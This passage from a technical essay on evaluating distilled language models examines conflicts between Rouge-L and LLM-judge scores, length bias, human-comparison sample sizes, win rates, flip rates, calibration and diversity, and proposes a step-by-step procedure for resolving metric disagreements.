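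Another of their UnNI items, answered by students based on OPT, shows a larger error in the other direction. The students must complete "I asked if he wanted to go for coffee, but he said" with "no", "not" or "didnt". The reverse-KL student copies the sentence with a grammatical mistake and leaves the blank empty. Its answer scores 80 because ten of its twelve words match the reference in order. The DRKL student is the only one of the ten to choose "no", but it adds an odd remark about coffee and scores 30.

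### Is a gap of 25 points plausible?

Such errors could hide a 25-point gap in quality only if they occurred on a large share of the items and nearly always favoured the same student. The rotation item doesn't fit that pattern, because AB reaches the wrong conclusion and Sym-KL reaches none, so a judge should rate both low.

Other results also suggest that the gap is too large. When two students of the same size tested by Ko and colleagues scored within 0.15 Rouge-L points of each other on a test set, their judge ratios differed by at most 4.5 points. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap either. If the judge rated about 100 answers from each student and the ratings varied by 2.5 points, chance would rarely produce a gap in judge ratio above 7 points.

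The judge's scores also vary across test sets in ways that are hard to explain by the training objective. Reverse KL and AB score well on SelfInst and VicunaEval but close to the minimum on UnNI. Sym-KL does badly on SelfInst and well on the other two. If the published scores are averages of about 100 ratings from 1 to 10, multiplied by ten, then at least 87 of the reverse-KL student's UnNI answers got the lowest possible rating. Yet its Rouge-L on UnNI is within 0.6 points of the best student's.

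The most likely explanation is an error in individual runs. For example, a script might have paired a student's answers with the wrong prompts, or sent the judge empty or truncated text. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. Anyone with the stored answers could test it by having the judge rate 20 of them again, then rate 20 deliberately paired with the wrong prompts. If the second group averages about 1.1, as the reverse-KL student did, mismatched prompts are a likely cause.

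The answer matters for the paper's conclusion. Luong and colleagues take DRKL's having the highest average on both scores as a sign of better answers rather than more overlap with the references. On average judge score, DRKL leads the runner-up, SRKL, by 7.0 points. Without UnNI, the lead shrinks to 1.9 points and the runner-up is reverse KL, which is also second by average Rouge-L. Both scores then suggest a small advantage over reverse KL, and the judge's ranking is far less surprising.

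### Students that outscore their teacher

On VicunaEval, the 7-billion-parameter MiniLLM student has a Rouge-L of 20.7 and its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher has 19.4. The judge ratio is higher for the teacher, at 65.1 compared with 64.1 for the student. Neither gap means much alone, since a 1-point judge gap on 80 questions could easily arise by chance and the Rouge-L gap is only one or two standard errors. But all seven original MiniLLM students beat their teacher by Rouge-L on VicunaEval, and only one does so by judge ratio.

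The results of Ko and colleagues show the same tendency over many more students. Seven student models, seven methods and three test sets give 147 comparisons between a student and its teacher. The student has the higher Rouge-L in 55 and the higher judge ratio in only 6, all among those 55. On VicunaEval, three of the smallest GPT-2 students have a higher Rouge-L than their teacher, but their judge ratios are between 20 and 23 and the teacher's is 33.

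The MiniLLM team may be partly right that training only on fixed text limits the teacher. But if on-policy training made the student's answers better overall, the judge should favour the student more often too. The explanation doesn't fit one of the OPT results either. Ko and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter SFT baseline, which was also trained on fixed text, but without a teacher, has higher Rouge-L scores than the 2.7-billion-parameter teacher on SelfInst (13.1 against 11.2) and S-NI (25.0 against 19.2). Poor tuning may have lowered the teacher's scores, but its judge ratio on SelfInst is still higher than the baseline's (25.6 against 22.1), so wording or length probably affects the Rouge-L comparison too.

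Another possible cause is confidence. Reverse KL made the student models in Luong and colleagues' paper more confident than their teacher, which can raise Rouge-L at temperature 1. This is easy to test by generating the teacher's answers again at temperature 0.5 and with greedy decoding. If the teacher then matches the students' Rouge-L, their lead came from sharper probabilities, and a user could get the same benefit by lowering the teacher's temperature.

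Style is another possible explanation, especially on VicunaEval. Scoring the student and the teacher against human-written references as well would show how much of the lead depends on ChatGPT's wording.

For these reasons, a higher Rouge-L than the teacher's shouldn't count as evidence that the student has surpassed it. That claim requires at least a judge comparison that also favors the student, as with Ko and colleagues' largest DISTILLM student. On DollyEval, that student scores higher than its teacher on both the judge ratio (59.9 against 56.9) and Rouge-L (29.7 against 27.6).

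### A warning from question answering

The same conflict between scores appears in research on hallucination detection. A hallucination detector flags a language model's answers when they are likely to be false. To test one, researchers need to know which answers really are false. Many have used Rouge-L to decide, labeling an answer false if its score is below 30.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The measure of a detector's success is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are results for answers by Mistral 7B to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches:

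| Detector | AUROC with Rouge-L labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own answer) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between sampled answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| eRank (a measure of the model's internal activity) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The abstract gives the drop in perplexity's score as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. Because guessing scores 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which may be a more informative way to describe the drop.

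The last row of the table suggests why. With Rouge-L labels, answer length is a better detector than any of the other three. The references are only a few words long and Mistral often replied in whole sentences, so Rouge-L labelled many correct answers false just for being long. Any detector that responded to length therefore looked good at finding false answers. Rouge-L counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini counted 39.0%. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the two figures were much closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

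Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with their labels was 0.72, and Rouge-L's was 0.14. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the results show that GPT-4o-mini was usually right in those cases, but not how often Rouge-L is wrong on an ordinary answer.

Only part of this applies to distillation. Distillation researchers average Rouge-L scores instead of applying a cutoff of 30, and their S-NI and UnNI results usually leave out short references, so the worst errors in the question-answering study don't arise there. The drops in AUROC in that study also varied greatly between models. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700.

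Rouge-L can still be useful for short answers. Without the cut-off and with no examples in the prompt, it separated the answers that GPT-4o-mini considered correct from the rest better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other automatic measures did. Its AUROC was 0.88 on Llama's answers and 0.83 on Mistral's. The fixed cut-off therefore probably caused much of the disagreement with the judge.

The effect of length does carry over, at least on DollyEval and SelfInst, which keep their short references. Researchers who choose methods by Rouge-L on these sets may be selecting ones that give short responses, much as detector researchers were selecting detectors that were sensitive to length.

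### Causes and how to recognise them

A disagreement between the scores can have several causes at once. The table lists the common ones.

| Cause | Score it distorts | Visible sign | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Rouge-L, and sometimes the judge | One student's answers are much longer | Compare the students only on items where their answers have similar lengths |
| Wording | Rouge-L | The lead appears only on sets whose references share a source | Add references from another source for 100 items |
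| Factual errors | Rouge-L | Answers match the reference except for a name, date or number | Check these details by hand in the 50 answers with the most overlap |
| No final answer | Rouge-L | The student describes a method or repeats the prompt | Count the answers that give a verdict, on items that ask for one |
| Faulty references | Rouge-L, and a judge that relies on the reference | The judge rates the reference itself poorly when it is submitted as an answer | Remove the faulty items for every student and score again |
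| Judge bias | Judge | The preference changes with the order of the answers, or follows a style | Reverse the order, then try a judge from another developer |
| A broken run | Either | One student's score collapses on a single test set | Read the raw answers and ratings, then run the scoring again |
| Noise | Either | The gap is less than about two standard errors | Compute the paired interval and repeat with new seeds |

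Factual errors are easy to overlook because the faulty answer often reads well. Ko and colleagues print their largest students' answers to a DollyEval prompt that asks for the dates in a paragraph about Daniel Leavitt, who was born on November 16, 1813 and married in 1838. The SeqKD student puts the birth in 2013 and invents a day and month for the wedding. The GKD student gets the birth date right but also invents a wedding day, and it gives places instead of events. Ko and colleagues mark SeqKD's answer wrong and GKD's partly right. SeqKD's answer still scores higher on Rouge-L, 44 to 22, because it shares phrases such as "Daniel Leavitt was born" with the reference answer.

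A student can score well by repeating a mistake in the reference. In one of the UnNI items that Luong and colleagues print, the instruction is to find different names for the same thing in a passage and write a question about them. The passage names the capitals of three US states. The reference asks for the capital of the United States, which the passage never mentions. The DRKL student writes the same question and gets a Rouge-L of 100. A judge that checks the answer against the instruction could reasonably give it a low rating, which would be a better measure of its quality than the Rouge-L score.

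When a student model's answers are longer and score higher with the judge but lower on Rouge-L, the extra words may be useful detail that Rouge-L penalises or padding that the judge rewards. Average length can't distinguish the two, so someone has to read the answers.

### Resolving a disagreement

The following procedure applies when student A has the higher Rouge-L and student B has the higher judge score. It needs the scores for every item, not just the averages.

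1. **Check that both leads are real.** Compute the paired difference and its 95% interval for each score. If either interval includes zero, the scores don't clearly conflict, and the right report is that one of them found no difference. MiniLLM and word-level distillation on DollyEval would probably stop here.
2. **Look for a broken run.** Compare each student's scores across the test sets, and look at how many answers got the lowest rating. Read 20 answers with their prompts and the judge's explanations. The UnNI scores for reverse KL and AB should go no further until someone has done this.
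3. **Repeat the judge's comparison with the order reversed.** If B's lead disappears, the judge's bias was the cause. Otherwise, keep the average of both orders for the next steps.
4. **Find the items that conflict.** For each item, subtract B's Rouge-L from A's, and do the same with the judge's ratings. Keep the items on which the two differences have opposite signs. Divide each difference by its standard deviation over all items, so that the two scales are comparable, and sort by the smaller of the two in absolute size. The items at the top are those on which both scores clearly prefer different students.
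5. **Read the top 40 without knowing which student wrote which answer.** For each, write down the better answer and one main cause from the table. A second person should do at least half of them independently. If 20 of the 40 have the same cause, its share among conflicts of this kind is probably between 35% and 65%.
6. **Run the confirming test for the most common cause on the whole test set.** Apply any correction to every student, including the teacher and the SFT baseline.
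7. **Score again.** If the corrected scores agree, report the original and corrected results together, with the reason for the change.
8. **If they still disagree, ask people about a random sample.** Two people compare A's and B's answers to 100 randomly chosen items, without seeing any scores. The conflicting items from step 4 are good for finding causes, but they are a biased sample and can't show which student is better overall.
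9. **Don't average the two scores.** An average hides the conflict, and its result depends on how someone chose to weight two unrelated scales. If people prefer B, report B as the better student and say what Rouge-L missed. If they have no clear preference, report that the evidence doesn't separate the students.

Steps 1 and 2 need no new data if the team has kept its output, and they explain the most striking disagreements in the published cases above. Reading 40 pairs of answers takes one person an hour or two. Often nobody on the project has read that many answers side by side before, and doing so may reveal problems that affect both scores.

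## Checking the result by other means

A student can do well on both Rouge-L and a judge's ratings and still get its facts wrong, know no more than its base model, or answer a particular question quite differently from its teacher. Other tests can catch each of these problems, some with human help and some with only a short script.

### How many prompts a human comparison needs

In Gu and colleagues' blind comparison, volunteers preferred MiniLLM to all three baselines and found it comparable to its teacher, but they judged answers to only 50 SelfInst prompts. One answer to a prompt for synonyms of "Sincerely" included "Gullibly" and "Weirdly", which a person can immediately reject.

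The team stopped at 50 prompts because more of them made little difference to the results. That can be true of a strong preference, but a weak one needs many more prompts. If people prefer the better student in a share w of the comparisons that aren't ties, the number of such comparisons needed to detect this 80% of the time is about

n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5) ]²

| Share won by the better student | Comparisons needed, without ties | Prompts needed if 30% are ties |
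|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,120 |
| 60% | 194 | 277 |
| 65% | 85 | 121 |
| 70% | 47 | 67 |

With 50 prompts and 15 ties, a student has to win at least 24 of the other 35 comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A finding that two models are "comparable" is even weaker evidence. If the student won 18 of the 35 and the teacher 17, the student's true share of wins could be anywhere from 36% to 67%. Asking more people about the same 50 prompts averages out personal taste, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other prompts.

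Raters also differ in how strict they are. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distilled the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Three people rated the answers to multi-turn conversations from 1 to 5. The teacher averaged 3.71, the lowest of the five models, although GPT-4 had rated it highest on the same dataset. One person gave it 3.27, and the other two gave it 3.95 and 3.90. Comparing each rater's own scores across models is more informative. All three preferred the distilled 8B model to the undistilled one, but the undistilled 70B model to the distilled one.

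Length may explain the second preference. The undistilled 70B model wrote about 13% more words than the distilled one, often going over the limit in the prompt, and GPT-4 rated it higher. Shirgaonkar and colleagues list other pitfalls. Small changes to a judge's prompt can change its ratings, so they suggest averaging over several wordings. Criteria can also conflict. For example, "I don't know the answer" is harmless but unhelpful. For medical questions, they read samples instead of using ratings, because rating those answers takes expert knowledge.

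### Imitating style without gaining ability

Even a large human comparison can miss a lack of knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. This is SeqKD with a teacher whose probabilities aren't available. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and the majority of three ratings decided each prompt. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

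The team then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. An answer counts only if it matches a stored answer exactly. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the varied conversations made the students worse at factual questions but more similar to ChatGPT in how they sounded. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the student trained on the most data 81%, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83%. Word overlap with ChatGPT's answers rose from 19.5 to 42.5. The students would therefore have appeared to improve whether they were scored by word overlap, a model judge or human raters.

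Some of the drop in the table may come from answer format. A student model trained on conversations might put the right name in a full sentence and fail the exact match, whereas the factual training set taught students to reply in a few words. Format probably does not explain the whole drop, because training on the varied conversations also did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, or HumanEval, a programming test. A tester can separate format errors from wrong answers by also counting answers that contain the right name anywhere.

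Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a better base model helps more than further imitation. Their experiments don't cover students that learn from the teacher's probabilities or from their own outputs, so their warning applies most directly to SeqKD. But any distillation paper that reports only Rouge-L and judge ratings could miss the same problem.

### Tests with checkable answers

IFEval tests one part of instruction following without a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The program doesn't check the rest of the answer. If a prompt asks for under 100 words on Dutch painting with the keyword "Vermeer", a 60-word answer that includes the keyword passes even if it is about another subject. InFoBench covers more by splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 separate requirements, but a person or a model judge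 has to decide whether each one is met.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, used both, along with BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher on Tulu 3, a set of 939,000 instructions with responses, and trained 8-billion-parameter students on the same data:

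| Model | IFEval | InFoBench | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.8 | 90.3 | 59.7 | 41.9 | 57.4 | 66.4 |
| SFT baseline | 69.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| GKD | 69.0 | 80.3 | 42.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 51.5 |
| SeqKD | 63.6 | 81.6 | 42.2 | 30.6 | 34.6 | 50.5 |

Neither distillation method closed any of the 15-point gap between the SFT baseline and the teacher. On the two instruction-following tests, SeqKD lost 5.9 points on IFEval but gained 1.4 on InFoBench. An IFEval score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so SeqKD's loss is probably real, while GKD's half-point deficit could easily be noise.

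Distillation's lead over SFT depended heavily on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, distillation beat SFT by up to 5 points on average, and it stayed ahead up to about 80,000. The standard procedure, with 12,500 Dolly examples, therefore tests distillation where its advantage is largest, and a lead over the SFT baseline may not hold for a developer with a million examples. Part of the 5 points could also come from extra training, because the students went through the same fine-tuning as the baseline before distillation.

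Distillation helped again on the full dataset when Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model trained on much more varied data. The student's average rose by about 4 points. Imitation can thus raise scores on ability tests if the student can learn something from the teacher that it can't learn from the training data alone.

Specialised training can help too. In *DistiLLM-2*, the successor to DISTILLM, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 mathematics model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The student's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 25.6% to 35.6%. This fits the earlier result with short factual questions, since the training problems resembled the test problems. The evidence that the new method beats older ones is weaker. DISTILLM and GKD reached 34.5% and 34.2% on MATH, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level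 word problems, DISTILLM-2's lead over DISTILLM is 0.7 points, or nine of 1,319 questions.

A test also has to suit the student's level. Li and colleagues report 2.08% for their AED student on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and 0.42% for the reverse-KL student. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the AED student got five of 240 answers right and the reverse-KL student got one. Their results on MATH-500 are much better evidence.

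The prompt can matter more than distillation. On GSM8K, the undistilled 8B model of Shirgaonkar and colleagues scored 4.9% when it had to answer directly. Distillation raised this to 15.5%, but the undistilled model reached 57.3% when prompted to give its reasoning. The distilled student's advantage is that it writes far fewer tokens, so a fair table would list token counts next to accuracy. The teacher should also be tested with its best prompt. On HELP, a test of logical inference, the distilled 8B student scored 58.0%, which beat the teacher's direct answers (52.2%) but not its answers with reasoning (59.9%).

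### Win rates on open-ended prompts

Many newer papers measure how often a judge prefers the student's answer to one from a fixed baseline model. The main results in *DistiLLM-2* use three such suites instead of the five standard sets. These are the scores for its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 student, in percent:

| | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
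| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Student before distillation | 51.1 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| GKD | 66.1 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| DISTILLM | 66.3 | 44.6 | 58.2 |
| DISTILLM-2 | 69.9 | 47.1 | 59.1 |
| Teacher | 88.4 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The same student wins 70% of its comparisons in one column and 47% in the next, mainly because the opponent in the first, text-davinci-003, is older and weaker. A win rate means little without the names of the baseline and the judge, and an average over the three columns mixes different scales. The table may also contain a copying error, because the UltraFeedback scores for GKD (57.74) and DISTILLM (58.18) are identical for this student and for one from a different model family.

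These are plain win rates, which a student can raise by writing longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction. A program fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the judge's choice:

Chance that the judge prefers the student = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d + c))

Here a reflects the student's quality compared with the baseline, d is how much longer the student's answer is, b is the effect of length, and c adjusts for the instruction. The program then sets d to 0 and averages the predictions to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

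Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons with answers that are always one unit longer, and b is 0.6. Ignoring c, a + 0.6 must equal 0.405, the log-odds of 60%. So a is −0.195 and the length-controlled win rate is 45%, which means the student's lead came entirely from length.

*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, reports that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. That result concerns chatbots of widely varying quality, not students from the same base model. Length also still affects the corrected win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length the prompts asked for. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short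 to be useful, but the range is wider than DISTILLM-2's lead in any column above.

Evaluation methods vary across papers from 2025 and 2026. DISTILLM-2 keeps the older Rouge-L set-up only for a side comparison of training speed. Li and colleagues keep all five test sets and add pairwise judging by GPT-5.4 on S-NI and 500 UnNI prompts. In these comparisons, AED won more often than it lost against each of four competitors. Liu and colleagues use neither the five test sets nor a win-rate suite.

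For a student trained on Dolly, I would keep the five sets and add a win-rate suite, because dropping the sets would prevent comparison with earlier results. For a student trained on hundreds of thousands of varied instructions, length-controlled win rates and tests with checkable answers are a better main measurement. AlpacaEval isn't fully independent of the five sets, since it reuses the prompts of SelfInst and VicunaEval.

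### Agreement with the teacher

A developer who replaces a teacher with its student in a working product may care about individual answers as well as the average. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Their accuracy is the same whether they are right on the same 70 questions or are both right on only 40, with one right and the other wrong on each of the remaining 60.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures "flips" in compressed language models, which store the original model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The flip rate is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a compressed model loses 15 correct answers out of 100 and gains 15 others, its accuracy is unchanged but its flip rate is 30%. The same measure works for a distilled student and its teacher, and needs only the grades the tester already has. If the models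 sample their answers, the tester should also compare two runs of the teacher, because its answers will sometimes differ between runs.

KL divergence measures closeness in a different way. The 2024 study found that it correlates well with flips, but the link is loose for a single token:

| Teacher's top two probabilities | Student's | Forward KL | Does the likeliest token change? |
|---|---|---|---|
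| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.20 | No |

The second student is about 250 times further from its teacher, yet it picks the same token under greedy decoding. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how divergence relates to such choices in 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations. It compares each altered model with the original on identical text and records both the divergence and the share of positions where the most likely token changes. Cached answers and regression tests rely on exact agreement, so the changed tokens are the relevant measure for them.

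Matching the teacher more closely doesn't guarantee a better student. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes fidelity, or how well a student matches its teacher's predictions, from performance on new data. In one experiment, adding synthetic images to the training data raised fidelity but lowered test accuracy. When the teacher was a group of large models that clearly outperformed the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, report that strong small language models often differed from their teachers on complex reasoning tasks.

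Results from Li and colleagues show that the measures can rank students quite differently. For the first two columns below, they distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student. They measured reverse KL on the teacher's answers to S-NI prompts. The last column comes from separate students of the same size, trained on mathematics with another teacher. EOPD, AKL and ToDi are competing methods that combine forward and reverse KL.

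| Method | Reverse KL from the teacher | Average Rouge-L | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOPD | 2.35 | 26.3 | 40.7 |
| AED | 2.36 | 29.6 | 47.8 |
| ToDi | 2.57 | 28.9 | 9.8 |
| AKL | 2.59 | 29.2 | 7.2 |
| Plain reverse KL | 2.73 | 28.4 | 14.6 |

The two students closest to the teacher have the lowest and the highest Rouge-L. Both are far ahead in mathematics, so someone who chose by Rouge-L alone would have discarded EOPD, which has the lowest score. The student trained with plain reverse KL is the furthest from the teacher when measured by reverse KL, probably because it was trained on its own text and tested on the teacher's. A paper that claims that a student is close to its teacher should therefore say whose text was used for the measurement, and ideally report results on both.

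### Calibration and diversity

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the group's mismatch is 0.2. Gu and colleagues tested LLaMA students on SST2, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

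| Model | SST2: share of wrong answers | SST2: ECE | BoolQ: share of wrong answers | BoolQ: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.255 | 0.356 |
| Word-level distillation | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.365 | 0.682 |
| SeqKD | 0.335 | 0.243 | 0.372 | 0.681 |
| MiniLLM | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.322 | 0.502 |

MiniLLM is the best calibrated student on both tests. Gu and colleagues suspect that forward KL made the others put high probability on answers to which the teacher gives low probability. But overconfidence can't fully explain the figures. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. On SST2, word-level distillation has an ECE of 0.191 and an error rate of only 0.153, and on BoolQ all four models have an ECE above their error rate.

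Some predictions must therefore have been right more often than their probabilities implied. This could happen if the program used the raw probability of a label such as "Yes" while the model gave much of its probability to words that aren't labels. In that case, MiniLLM's advantage may partly reflect a stronger tendency to begin its answer with one of the requested labels. Rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1 would remove this effect. Neither test provides much evidence about calibration in long answers, where reverse KL can make a student more confident than its teacher.

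Gu and colleagues measure diversity by the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. This share is between 98.6% and 99.5% for the teacher, the SFT baseline and MiniLLM on both DollyEval and SelfInst, and they conclude that MiniLLM preserves diversity. But they compute the share separately for each generation seed, over the answers to all the prompts, so a student that gave exactly the same answer to a prompt under all five seeds could still score 99%. The measure detects repeated phrases but misses a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt, which is a known risk of reverse KL.

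Gu and colleagues also argue that one correct answer is enough for many uses, which is reasonable for factual questions but not for brainstorming. A better test uses the five answers that the standard procedure already generates for each prompt. The tester computes Rouge-L for each of the ten pairs of answers, averages over prompts, and does the same for the teacher at the same temperature. A much higher average for the student means that its answers vary less than the teacher's.

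### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| People prefer this student | Blind comparison in random order, with about 280 prompts if the expected preference is 60 to 40 and 30% are ties |
| The student is as good as its teacher | An interval for its win share against the teacher that rules out any loss worth caring about, with the teacher's best prompt and settings |
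| It follows instructions better | IFEval for constraints that code can check, plus InFoBench or human checks of the content |
| It knows more or reasons better | Knowledge or mathematics tests of the base model, SFT baseline and student, each with its best prompt |
| Distillation adds something to the training data | An SFT baseline with equal training time, at two or more data sizes |
| It competes with known chatbots | Length-controlled win rates, with the baseline, judge and average answer lengths |
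| It can replace the teacher in an existing product | The flip rate on that product's own prompts, next to the teacher's flip rate against itself |
| Its predictions are closer to the teacher's | KL divergence and the share of matching top tokens, on both models' text |
| Its confidence is trustworthy | Calibration error and accuracy on the intended task, with label probabilities rescaled |
| Its answers are as varied as the teacher's | Overlap between several answers to the same prompt, for both models at the same temperature |
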